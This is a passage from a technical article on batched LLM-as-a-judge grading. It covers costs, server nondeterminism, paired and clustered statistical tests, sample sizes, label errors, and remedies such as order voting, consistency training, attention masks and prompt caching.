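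It is better to choose neighbours by human labels than by the judge's own verdicts, which contain the noise that the test is meant to measure. Some targets should come first in the prompt, where no earlier verdict can affect them, so any difference must come from the neighbours' texts. Real batches are usually more mixed than these test batches, so the result shows the direction of an effect better than its usual size.

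### Comparing setups at equal cost

Every combination of model and batch size needs a cost per item as well as an agreement score. Srivastava and colleagues write the cost in tokens, and adding prices gives

$$\text{cost per item}=p_{\text{in}}\left(\frac{S}{k}+L\right)+p_{\text{out}}(R+V),$$

where S is the number of tokens in the shared instructions and examples, L the tokens in an item, R the reasoning tokens per item, V the tokens in a verdict, and the two p's the prices of input and output tokens. Discounts for reusing instructions reduce the cost of S.

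This example uses the same two invented judges. The prompt has 900 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens per item, and each verdict takes 20 tokens, with no reasoning. In this example, the strong judge costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the weak judge costs a fifth of that.

| Setup | Agreement | Cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge, alone | 90% | $3.30 |
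| Strong judge, batches of 25 | 88% | $0.71 |
| Weak judge, alone | 84% | $0.66 |
| Weak judge, batches of 25 | 78% | $0.14 |

The strong judge in batches costs almost the same as the weak judge alone, at 5 cents more per 1,000 items, and agrees with people 4 percentage points more often. The team originally compared the strong judge alone with the weak judge in batches, and the first of those setups costs 23 times as much as the second.

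A user can spend the money saved by a cheap setup on repeated votes, so the plot should include those options too. Five votes from the weak judge in batches cost 71 cents, the same as one vote from the strong judge in batches. With items judged one at a time, $3.30 buys either one vote from the strong judge or five from the weak judge. Three votes from the strong judge in batches cost less, at $2.12.

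Majority-vote agreement has to be measured in actual runs, not calculated from single-vote figures by assuming independent errors, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same item. Each batched vote should use a new random partition of the items, since Korikov and colleagues gained almost nothing over single passages when they averaged repeated scores from identical batches.

For a judge that reasons, R can outweigh all other costs. Sharing the instructions among 25 items saves the strong judge $2.59 per 1,000 items. If batching also cut its reasoning from 2,950 tokens to 710, as in the study by Srivastava and colleagues, that would save another $33.60. Costs should therefore be calculated from the provider's record of tokens used, including failed and repeated calls. Because prices change, the results should include tokens as well as money. Where individual decisions matter,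 as in grading, they should also include the flip rate between partitions alongside the agreement score, since two setups with the same cost and agreement may differ in how much each student's grade depends on chance.

### Noise from the server

Identical prompts can also produce different verdicts because of the rounding noise mentioned at the start. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that this noise arises because kernels, the programs that do the server's arithmetic, split up long sums differently depending on the server's batch size. *DiFR* (2025) adds that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, other users' requests can affect which parts process it.

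*The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses the term "batch invariance" to mean that a request gets the same output regardless of which other requests share its server batch. Ordinary servers do not provide it, even at temperature zero.

This noise may differ between single-item and batched grading. Single-item grading sends thousands of short requests, which the server can process many at a time, while batched prompting sends a few long ones. In a batched reply, later verdicts also depend on the text of earlier ones, so one rounding difference can change several verdicts. The plan above therefore repeats both kinds of prompt unchanged.

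*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides a template for measuring the noise. The protocol sends the same prompt at temperature zero under different server conditions, such as alone and in server batches of up to 32, and compares the replies in pairs. Some prompts are safety tests, such as harmful requests the model should refuse. Others are ordinary questions, used to check whether refusals change more often than other answers.

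In the first experiment, with three small models, automatic scoring found changes for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary ones. Kadadekar then had 63 apparent changes checked by hand, and only 17 were real. Many of the rest were reworded refusals that the scoring program had misclassified. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although it relies on a single reviewer. A judge that writes one digit per item avoids this problem because its answers can't be reworded. Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate for safety prompts ranged from 0% to 2.39%, so the rate for one model doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

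To test whether the kernels were responsible, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed before. 22 labels changed with the standard kernels of vLLM, a widely used serving program, and none changed with batch-invariant kernels. Because the prompts were selected this way, 22 out of 55 is not a general rate. The test also used only one type of chip. A further experiment varied which requests shared a server batch and found no overall effect, but it could detect only differences of about 4.7 points or more, and requests were confirmed to have run together in just 22.1% of cases.

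A user with a private server can test a judge the same way by sending identical prompts one at a time and then together, and counting the verdicts that change. Turning on batch-invariant kernels should bring that count close to zero. Any verdicts that still change between two partitions then do so because of the prompts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this remedy for another serving program. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that higher numerical precision also reduces the noise considerably.

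Other server settings, such as prefix caching, have to stay the same throughout the test. Prefix caching stores the computation for text that several prompts share. In Verma's tests on mathematics problems, switching it on changed the text of 34–47% of replies. Average accuracy changed by less than a point, but 1.1–2.0% of answers went from right to wrong. If the server used prefix caching only for the single-item runs, such changes would look like effects of batching.

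With a hosted model, the only option is to repeat identical prompts and measure how often the verdicts change. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, and the chance that two runs gave different verdicts on an item ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the rate was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Noise near the top of this range is about as large as the effect of a new partition on some of the models that Xie and Alanwar tested.

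Ayyagari recommends at least five repeats and warns that a provider may return stored replies, which would make a judge look more stable than it is. Adding a unique meaningless string to each request prevents this, but it also changes the prompt slightly, so the repeats measure the judge's sensitivity to a trivial edit as well as the noise.

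## Analysing the results: pairing, clustering and sample size

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 2,000 items, once with each item alone and once in batches of 25. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Right in batches | Wrong in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 1,470 | 130 |
| Wrong alone | 90 | 310 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, a loss of (130 − 90)/2,000 = 2.0 points, and 220 items (11%) change between right and wrong. McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the imbalance between 130 and 90. If batching made no difference on average, each changed item would be equally likely to go either way, so

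$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{130-90}{\sqrt{220}}=2.70,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. The 1,780 items that stayed right or stayed wrong don't enter the formula.

The test is more precise because it compares the two verdicts on each item. The paired difference of 2.0 points has a standard error of 0.74 points. Treating the two sets of verdicts as if they came from different items would raise the standard error to 1.29 and lower z to 1.55. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired differences for this reason whenever two systems answer the same questions.

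When few items change, the choice between versions of McNemar's test matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios. The exact version, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, was so conservative that it missed real differences. The mid-p version had more power and never exceeded the intended 5% false-alarm rate. In one medical example with 16 changes in one direction and 6 in the other, the exact version gives p = 0.053 and the mid-p version gives p = 0.035.

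McNemar's test measures only the imbalance between the two kinds of change, so the flip rate needs its own analysis.

### Items in one prompt are not independent

The formula treats the 220 changes as separate coin tosses, but the verdicts on a batch come from a single reply. If the judge starts harshly and carries on that way, several items in the batch may go wrong together. Let ρ be the correlation between the changes in correctness of two items in the same batch. With batches of k items, the variance of the average change grows by the factor

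$$1+(k-1)\rho.$$

With k = 25 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2 ≈ 1.48, and z falls from 2.70 to about 1.8. The 95% interval for the loss widens from (0.5, 3.5) to (−0.2, 4.2) points. Even a correlation this small can make a clear result inconclusive, because each item shares its batch with 24 others.

The value 0.05 is an assumption, and a real analysis has to estimate it. When Xie and Alanwar allowed for clustering, the standard deviation of their estimated membership effect changed only by a factor of 0.90 to 1.19. Those factors would leave z between 2.3 and 3.0 in the example. However, the correlation can be different for a loss in accuracy than for a membership effect. Miller found factors from 1.10 to 3.05 on three benchmarks with related questions, such as several about the same passage.

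The factor can be below 1 because changes within a batch can offset each other. If a batch makes the judge more lenient, it is more likely to grade answers that deserve a "yes" correctly and less likely to grade the others correctly. The correlation may then be close to zero for accuracy but substantial for the share of positive verdicts.

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* used McNemar's test and intervals that assume independence, and notes that this may understate the uncertainty. Its batches held 20 papers, so a within-batch correlation of 0.05 would widen the intervals by a factor of √1.95, or about 1.4. The large shift in the review of merging software models would still be clearly distinguishable from zero. Llama's gain in F2 on code comments might not be, because widening its published interval of +0.012 to +0.180 by that factor gives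 about −0.02 to +0.21, which includes zero.

### Resampling batches instead of items

The simplest way to allow for clustering is a bootstrap over batches. The example has 80 batches:

1. Draw 80 batches at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all 25 items of each drawn batch, with their single-item and batched verdicts, and recalculate the loss.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

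A formula from Miller does the same job without resampling. Let dᵢ be the change on item i (−1 if it went from right to wrong, +1 for the reverse, 0 otherwise) and d̄ the average change. Then

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{batches}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch}}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the changes within each batch before squaring, so changes in the same direction add more to the variance. Dividing this variance by the ordinary one gives the growth factor, and subtracting 1 and dividing by 24 gives an estimate of ρ. With 80 batches and a true ρ of 0.05, the estimate has a margin of about ±0.03. The same 2,000 items make only 20 batches of 100, which is too few for a reliable standard error.

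McNemar's test also has a clustered version, by Durkalski and colleagues, which *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* applied to patients and relatives who answered the same questions. For batches of equal size, it replaces the 220 under the square root with the sum of (bⱼ − cⱼ)² over the batches, where bⱼ and cⱼ are the counts of the two kinds of change in batch j. With ρ = 0.05, that sum would be about 500 and z would again be about 1.8.

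Comparing two partitions requires clustering in two directions, because each item has one set of neighbours in the first partition and another in the second. Whether its verdict flips may be correlated with flips among both sets. The usual estimate of the variance, which Xie and Alanwar also use, is

$$V=V_1+V_2-V_{12}.$$

V₁ clusters the items by their batch in the first partition, and V₂ by their batch in the second. V₁₂ clusters only items that share both batches, and subtracting it avoids counting the same variation twice. Of the 24,000 pairs that share a batch in the first partition, only about 290 would share one again in a random second partition. If ρ were 0.05 in both partitions, the variance would grow by a factor of about 3.4.

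Items can also be related independently of batching. SciEntsBank contains many answers to the same question, and a judge that misreads the reference answer may grade all of them wrongly. Answers are then clustered by question as well as by batch.

### How many items the test needs

For one yes-or-no verdict per item in each condition, Miller's sample-size formula, with the factor for clustering added, becomes

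$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{F-\delta^2}{\delta^2}\,\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big].$$

Here δ is the smallest loss the test should detect, and F is the share of items that change. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true loss is δ. To detect a loss of 2 points when 11% of items change, the test needs about 2,150 independent items, or about 4,700 items in batches of 25 with ρ = 0.05. With 2,000 items clustered this way, the power to detect that loss is about 44%, and the smallest loss detectable with 80% power is 3.1 points.

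Running several partitions reduces the number of items needed. If 12% of verdicts change between two random partitions, the variance of a batched verdict around the item's own average is half of that, or 0.06. Averaging an item's correctness over three partitions removes two thirds of this variance, and the required number of independent items falls from 2,150 to about 1,400. The plan in the previous section already includes three partitions, so this requires no extra runs.

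Detecting flips above the baseline usually takes far fewer items than detecting a loss in accuracy, because the effect is larger. Suppose 12% of verdicts change with a new partition and 5% change when the user only rewords the instruction. The difference is 7 points, 3.5 times the loss in accuracy, and the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. In the least favourable case, where no item flips in both comparisons, about 265 independent items are enough, or about 580 with the clustering factor of 2.2. A 7-point difference is realistic for ambiguous tasks, since the smallest difference Xie and Alanwar measured for their five smaller models on harm and grading was 6.5 points. But on star ratings, Granite's flip rate was 3.5% against a baseline of 2.1%, and detecting that difference would take about 2,200 items.

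A test with several models and batch sizes also produces many p-values, some of which will be low by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, applies this correction to all comparisons and calculates clustered standard errors and sample sizes.

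### Showing that the loss is small

A user who wants to adopt batching needs evidence that it does little harm, and a non-significant loss does not provide it. In the example, the loss is no longer significant after allowing for clustering, but the data are still compatible with a loss of 4 points. A smaller, noisier test would be even less likely to find a significant loss.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any accuracy loss from batching is acceptably small, rather than evidence that a loss exists. The user first sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and batching passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a 95% interval and a margin with a practical justification, set before anyone sees the data. With a margin of 3 points, batching fails in the example whether or not the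 analysis allows for clustering.

The confidence level has to be fixed in advance too. After allowing for clustering, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 4.2 points and the 90% interval to 3.8. With a margin of 4 points, batching would fail at 95% and pass at 90%, so a user who chose the level after seeing the results could decide the outcome. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which takes its margins from the data, calls them "exclusion bounds" and does not claim equivalence. Reporting the largest loss consistent with the data is still useful, because readers can compare it with their own limits.

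*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases the margin on the natural variation among human annotators. For batching, the rate at which two annotators disagree would be far too wide a margin because, as with the tweet coders, it doesn't measure a net loss of accuracy. The difference between the annotators' accuracies would be a better guide.

An equivalence test sets a limit in both directions. It suits quantities such as the share of comments a moderation system flags, where an increase may be as bad as a decrease. A margin that works for one kind of test may be useless for the other. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can stand in for a human annotator, has a margin calibrated for non-inferiority. Adding a limit in the other direction lowered the pass rate for the better model from 98.4% to 3.0%.

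A non-inferiority test can require a very large sample when the true loss is close to the margin. If batching had no effect on average, about 2,150 independent items would give the test an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points. If the true loss were 1 point, the same chance would require about 8,600 independent items, or about 19,000 with the clustering in the example. A user who also cares about individual verdicts should set a separate limit for the flip rate.

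### Errors in the human labels

Wrong labels make a real loss look smaller. When the judge changes its verdict on an item with a wrong label, an improvement counts as a mistake and a mistake as an improvement. If a share η of the labels is wrong, independently of the verdicts, then

$$\text{observed loss}=(1-2\eta)\times\text{true loss}.$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the observed loss of 2.0 points corresponds to a true loss of 2.5 points. The true counts would be 135 and 85 instead of 130 and 90. Their total stays at 220 because whether a verdict changed doesn't depend on the label. If a share η of the labels is wrong, detecting the same true loss takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many items as with perfect labels, or 56% more when η is 0.1.

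However, label errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, because people probably mislabel borderline items most often, and the judge also tends to change its verdict on those items. Only the error rate among the changed items matters for the loss, since an item with the same verdict in both conditions adds nothing to the difference, whatever its label. If 30% of the labels on changed items were wrong, the true loss in the example would be 5 points.

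Several people can therefore relabel just the 220 changed items, without being told which verdict came from the batch. This takes about a ninth of the work of relabelling everything. It corrects the estimated difference in accuracy between the two conditions, but not the estimated accuracy of either one, which also depends on the other 1,780 labels.

### A shifted threshold or a worse ranking?

A judge can lose accuracy because it has become stricter or more lenient, or because it has become worse at telling good items from bad ones. Splitting the changed items by human label helps to distinguish the two. The 220 items in the example might divide like this:

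| Human label | Right alone, wrong in batches | Wrong alone, right in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 110 (yes to no) | 15 (no to yes) |
| No | 20 (no to yes) | 75 (yes to no) |

In total, 185 verdicts change from yes to no and 35 from no to yes. The share of positive verdicts falls by 7.5 points, almost four times the loss in accuracy. McNemar's test on the verdicts themselves gives z = 10.1 before adjusting for clustering. Most of the changes therefore come from the judge becoming stricter.

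If the judge also gives scores or probabilities, the user can lower the batched threshold until batches produce as many positive verdicts as single-item grading, then count the verdicts that still differ. Xie and Alanwar did this with majority votes over fifteen batches. For Gemma-4-E4B on the harm task, disagreement with single-item grading fell from 17.8% to 8.9%, so about half of it came from an overall shift in how often the judge gave positive verdicts. For Qwen3-8B on student answers, disagreement fell only from 13.7% to 13.5%.

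AUROC shows whether the ranking has become worse, provided ties don't distort it. On the harm task, AUROC rose for the four larger models, but these gains largely disappeared when Xie and Alanwar used the average rating implied by each model's probabilities, which avoids ties. The changes then ranged from only −0.011 to +0.012.

A mixed-effects model can estimate the shift and the change in discrimination together while also allowing for clustering:

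$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{yes})=\beta_0+\beta_1B+\beta_2L+\beta_3BL+u_{\text{item}}+v_{\text{batch}}.$$

B is 1 for a batched verdict and 0 for a single-item one, and L is +½ if the human label is yes and −½ if it is no. A negative β₁ means that batching makes the judge stricter, and a negative β₃ means that batching makes the judge worse at separating items labelled yes from items labelled no. The item term u accounts for items that tend to receive a yes in every condition. The batch term v applies only to batched verdicts and accounts for batches that are judged leniently or harshly as a whole. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* used a simpler model, with only an item term, to measure how strongly five language models' answers to the same 100 questions were related.

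The model can include several partitions, batch sizes and judges at once, but its coefficients are log-odds, so researchers should also report the average predicted change in percentage points. The model also assumes that a batch shifts all its items in the same direction. Contrast between neighbouring items can shift them in opposite directions, so it is worth checking the intervals against a bootstrap over batches.

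### Which effect the test estimates

Most statistical comparisons assume that treating one unit does not affect another's outcome. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. Vaccination is the standard example, because a vaccinated person can protect an unvaccinated neighbour. Hudgens and Halloran's *Toward Causal Inference with Interference* (2008) showed that under interference a treatment has several effects. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) summarises them as a direct effect of a unit's own treatment with the others' held fixed, an indirect effect of the others' treatment, a total effect that combines the two, and an overall effect of treating a group in a certain way.

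For a judge, the overall effect is the change from grading every item alone to grading them all in batches. An indirect effect corresponds to changing an item's neighbours while keeping it in a batch of 25. The direct effect has no clear counterpart, since an item can't share a prompt unless other items do too.

*Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) points out that the overall effect is defined only for a particular way of assigning treatments. With batches, this means that a statement such as "batching costs 2 points" is incomplete. Let Rᵢ(c) be 1 if the verdict on item i in context c is right and 0 if it is wrong. The effect in the example is then

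$$\tau=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_c\big[R_i(c)\big]-R_i(\text{alone})\Big),$$

where the expectation averages over random partitions of these 2,000 items into batches of 25. If a school batches answers by class, or a moderation queue suddenly fills with abuse, the neighbours come from a different distribution and τ may change, even with the same judge, prompt and batch size. A report of the result should therefore state the batch size, how the batches were formed and which pool the items came from.

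Batched prompting most closely resembles an experiment that randomly assigns people to groups, such as students to shared rooms. *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (Basse, Ding and colleagues, 2019) defines each person's treatment as the set of other people in the group. Its method suggests a test for interference that needs only one partition of the items into batches. If neighbours have no effect, every item would have received the same verdict in any other batch. The user can therefore keep the verdicts, reassign the items to batches thousands of times without rerunning the judge, and recalculate a statistic each time, such as the correlation between an item's grade and the average human grade of its neighbours. The p-value is the share of reassignments in which the statistic is at least as extreme as the one from the actual batches. Keeping each item's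 position fixed when it moves to another batch prevents an effect of position from looking like an effect of the neighbours.

This test needs no estimate of ρ, because the comparison comes from the random assignment. Testing is harder for narrower hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that five strong neighbours have the same effect as ten, which doesn't specify the verdict with any other number. Basse and colleagues show that simple shuffling can then produce combinations that no real assignment could. In the designs they study, a valid test compares only units with the relevant kinds of neighbours and shuffles only among units with the same attribute, which here is the human grade.

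## Remedies, what they leave and what they cost

When verdicts depend on the batch, the simplest remedy is to judge each batch several times in different orders and take a majority vote on each item. *BatchPrompt* (Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 320 yes-or-no questions about short passages. GPT-4 answered 90.6% correctly with one question per prompt. The table shows its accuracy in batches.

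| Questions per prompt | One order | Vote over five orders | Vote over nine orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| 32 | 87.8% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| 64 | 72.8% | 82.8% | 86.3% |

Voting recovered the whole loss in batches of 32 and most of it in batches of 64. It helped a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, less: its accuracy in batches of 32 rose from 70.0% to 77.8%, still below the 86.8% it achieved with single questions.

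Every extra order repeats the whole batch, and nine orders could take more input tokens than single-question prompts. To reduce this, Lin and colleagues had the model mark each answer as confident or not, and stopped repeating a question after two identical confident answers in a row. With this rule, up to five rounds in batches of 32 gave 90.9% accuracy for about 28% of the input tokens. However, the rule is a weak safeguard for individual verdicts, because both answers come from the same batch and the same neighbours can lead them to agree.

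### What a vote over orders leaves

Lin and colleagues measured accuracy, while Xie and Alanwar measured how the same kind of vote affects flips, using their five smaller models on harm and grading. They compared majority votes between two random partitions. Voting over three orders of each batch left 71–76% of the flips, five orders left 60–69%, and nine left 52–60%. For Qwen3-4B on student answers, nine orders lowered the flip rate from 12.9% to 7.4%.

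Many flips remain partly because every order in the vote has the same neighbours, so voting can't remove the effect of membership. The threshold model fitted to these runs predicts that 4.5–8.9% of items would still flip with an unlimited number of orders. The square-root law also limits the improvement. Even with no membership effect, the model predicts that nine orders would leave 42–45% of the flips. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting votes helped only slightly, leaving 49–60% of the flips.

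Drawing a new random partition for each vote takes the same compute as reordering one batch, and it averages over which items share a batch as well as their order. When Xie and Alanwar compared majority votes from two separate sets of three batches, 7.6–13.7% of decisions differed. This was 57–71% of the flip rate between single batches, somewhat better than voting over three orders of one batch. New partitions are also better for ranking, where averaging over regrouped batches improved agreement with people.

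The majority verdict of fifteen batches still differs from the single-item verdict on 8.4–17.8% of decisions. The average is 12.6%, compared with 16.0% for a single batch. Going from nine batches to fifteen changed the rate by at most 0.7 percentage points, so further votes would add little.

### Moving the threshold, or shrinking the batch

Resetting the threshold so that batches give as many positive decisions as single-item grading reduced the average disagreement for the majority vote of fifteen batches only from 12.6% to 10.4%. It cut Granite's disagreement on the harm task almost in half, from 17.6% to 9.8%, but made very little difference for most other combinations of model and task. On the two sets of Chinese comments, the closed model's batched decisions differed from its single-comment decisions about as often after the adjustment as before, because batching had changed which comments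 scored highest and a new threshold doesn't change their order.

Resetting the threshold is still worthwhile when the total matters, as with the number of comments sent to human moderators. It requires single-item verdicts on a sample. Xie and Alanwar set their thresholds on the same items they evaluated, so a threshold may do worse on new items.

Smaller batches are not much of a remedy either, since five items per prompt already changed 9–16% of single-item decisions.

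### Training a judge to give the same score in any order

Frohmann and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on order by further training. Their model scores the same set of passages in two random orders at each training step. For passage d, let s₁(d) and s₂(d) be the two scores, s̄(d) their average, and ỹ(d) a target score from a teacher model. Training minimises

$$\operatorname{mean}_d\big(s_1(d)-\tilde y(d)\big)^2+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\operatorname{mean}_d\big(s_i(d)-\bar s(d)\big)^2.$$

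The first part keeps the scores close to the target, and the second penalises differences between the two orders. If the target is 0.7 and the model gives 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the passage adds 0.01 to the first part and 0.01λ to the second. Without the first part, the model could bring the penalty to zero by giving every passage the same score. The teacher is normally the untrained model itself, so the method needs neither human labels nor a stronger model.

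The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The overlap column shows the similarity between the sets of passages a filter keeps under two orders, using the same measure as earlier. The next column shows how often another model's answer changed with the order when it answered questions from the five highest-scoring passages.

| Scorer | Overlap of kept passages | Answers that changed | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
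| Untrained | 0.439 | 22.1% | 0.370 |
| Untrained, average of ten orders | 0.707 | 15.7% | 0.465 |
| Trained on one order | 0.656 | 17.7% | 0.449 |
| Trained on shuffled orders, no penalty | 0.760 | 16.2% | 0.455 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.835 | 12.5% | 0.459 |

A single run of the model trained with the penalty was more stable than an average of ten runs of the untrained model. Much of the improvement in overlap came from training itself and from shuffling, and adding the penalty raised overlap from 0.760 to 0.835. The gain also held when other passages replaced some of the candidates, a change the model had not trained on.

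Training reduces the dependence but doesn't eliminate it. Reordering four or more responses to a prompt still changed the pair the model scored as best and worst 66% of the time, compared with 87% after training on one order. The loss also never compares a batched score with a single-item score, so a judge could become very consistent across batches but still be stricter than when it scores one item at a time. The method requires access to the model's weights, and scoring two orders roughly doubles the computation in each training step. Frohmann and colleagues tested it on search results, question answering and the ranking of responses, so its effect on student grades or harm ratings is unknown.

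### Masks that keep the items apart

Another approach is to use an attention mask so that the tokens of each item and its verdict can draw only on the shared instructions and that item. The model also uses token positions, so it would still process an item late in the prompt differently from the same item near the start. Giving every item the position numbers it would have directly after the instructions removes that difference, so the computation for each item is the same as if it were alone in the prompt.

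In *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*, Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026) used such a mask to answer many questions about a document at once, with no extra training. Across six models and four datasets, 91.3–100% of the answers were identical to those from separate prompts. For one-token answers, which are long enough for a grade, at least 99.1% were identical. They attribute the remaining differences to rounding. Their method answered up to seven times as many questions per second as ordinary separate prompts, and 2.1–2.7 times as many on short passages with one-token answers, the case closest to grading.

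Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, trained models with a similar mask to rank 25 films or books for a user. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and films, adding the mask and shared position numbers to the same training raised Kendall's tau between rankings from different input orders from 0.886 to 0.988. Tau was 0.919 with the mask alone and 0.539 with only the shared position numbers. NDCG@10 fell from 0.849 to 0.817, perhaps because the model could no longer compare the films with each other. Losing that comparison is a drawback in ranking, but it is the purpose of the mask when grading students.

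The mask has to cover the verdicts as well as the items. Xie and Alanwar point out that in some earlier designs the items could not attend to each other, but the text generated after them could attend to them all. The item labels also must not reveal position. Users of hosted models generally can't change the mask. Those who run their own models need software that supports custom masks, and Glavas and colleagues had not yet built their mask into vLLM.

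### One item per prompt, with the instructions cached

Evaluators can keep items separate by sending one per prompt, and prefix caching avoids most of the extra computation. The server can reuse its stored computation for the instructions whenever a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, even if the item that follows is different.

S is the number of tokens in the instructions, L is the number in each item, and c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal input price. The table applies Xie and Alanwar's cost formula to 1,000 tokens of instructions, 100 tokens per item, batches of 25 and c = 0.1. The last three columns give the cost of judging 100,000 items at the prices on Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page, including 20 output tokens per verdict but not the small cost of filling the cache.

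| Setup | Input cost per item | In full-price tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, uncached | S + L | 1,100 | $960 | $480 | $12.00 |
| Alone, cached | cS + L | 200 | $180 | $100 | $3.00 |
| Batched, uncached | S/k + L | 140 | $192 | $96 | $2.40 |
| Batched, cached | cS/k + L | 104 | $161 | $81 | $2.04 |

Caching alone therefore saves 900 of the 960 tokens per item that uncached batching would save. Judging items one at a time with a cache costs (c − 1/k)S more per item than uncached batching, so it is cheaper when c is below 1/k, or 4% for batches of 25. Anthropic charges 2.5% of the normal input price for cached tokens on Fable 5.2, 5% on Opus 5.5 and 10% on Haiku 5.5. OpenAI charges 5% on GPT-6.2 Astra and three other recent models, and 10% on most others since GPT-5.6. On a private server, reusing the instructions costs almost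 nothing.

These figures also weaken the case for voting and small batches. Two votes in cached batches of 25 cost 208 tokens per item, more than judging each item once on its own with a cache. Nine votes cost 936. An uncached batch of five costs 300 tokens per item, which is also more than judging items singly with a cache, and it is less stable.

### What can use up the saving

Both providers cache only prompts above a minimum length. OpenAI's minimum is 1,024 tokens on GPT-5.6 and later, so the 1,000 tokens of instructions in the example would fall just short, and OpenAI would charge full price for all 1,100 tokens per item. Anthropic's minimum is 512 tokens on its newest models and up to 4,096 on some older ones, and it returns no error when a prompt is too short to cache.

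Lengthening the instructions can save money. OpenAI gives the break-even length for N requests as 102.4 + 1,177.6/N tokens at the prices of most of its recent models. For 2,000 items, extending instructions of 103 tokens or more to 1,024 would reduce the cost. Graded examples are a sensible addition because they also give the judge a fixed standard of comparison, but they can change the verdicts, so the user should test the longer prompt first.

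The instructions, including the request for a verdict, must come before the item. The user also has to mark the end of the shared text as the point where caching stops. Anthropic's automatic setting puts this mark at the end of the prompt, after the item. With that setting, calls would never reuse anything from the cache, and each would cost as much as 1,375 normal input tokens, because writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price.

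Calls that miss the cache are expensive for the same reason. If one call in ten misses and writes the instructions again, the average cost is

$$0.9\times100+0.1\times1{,}250+100=315$$

tokens per item instead of 200. Misses are likely when many calls start at once, because Anthropic's cache becomes available only after the first reply begins. It also expires after five minutes without use. At OpenAI, more than 15 requests a minute can spill over to machines that don't hold the stored text. The provider's usage records show how many tokens came from the cache, so the user can check after a few hundred calls.

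Request limits also make it slower to judge items one at a time. At 50 requests a minute, 2,000 single items take 40 minutes, while the same items in 80 batches take less than two. For work that can wait a day, the half-price services described at the start accept thousands of separate prompts in one submission.

Output can affect cost more than any of this. For the three Claude models in the table, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so a 20-token verdict costs as much as 100 input tokens in every setup. If the judge reasons before answering, caching no longer brings the cost of single items close to that of batches. At these prices, the reduction in reasoning that Srivastava and colleagues measured in batches would save the equivalent of 11,200 input tokens per item, over a hundred times the 96-token difference between cached single items and cached batches in the example.

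### Choosing between them

The choice depends first on how ambiguous the task is. A small version of the test described earlier, with about 600 items and no human labels, can measure how many verdicts change beyond the baseline, both between two random partitions and between batched and single-item grading.

If batching changes few verdicts by either comparison, as with the star ratings, it is reasonable to batch at a size where agreement with human labels has stayed high. If it changes many, the choice depends on how the verdicts will be used. A researcher who only needs the share of harmful comments in a large collection can batch them at random and correct the estimate using a sample judged one at a time. When a verdict determines a student's grade or whether someone's comment is removed, each item should have its own prompt. With Opus 5.5 and the prompt in the example, grading 2,000 answers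 individually costs about $2.00, compared with $1.62 in cached batches.

Batching saves more money when the instructions are longer. With 100 tokens of instructions and 500 per item, batches of 25 save only 16% even without a cache, which is little reason to batch an ambiguous task. With long instructions, caching provides most of the saving that batching would. Batching is still much cheaper when the instructions are long and the user can't cache them, or when the judge reasons at length. A user who can't afford single-item prompts in those cases should run the judge on several new random partitions of the items, take a vote on each item, and send the items with split votes to a person. This will still miss items that get the same wrong verdict in every batch.
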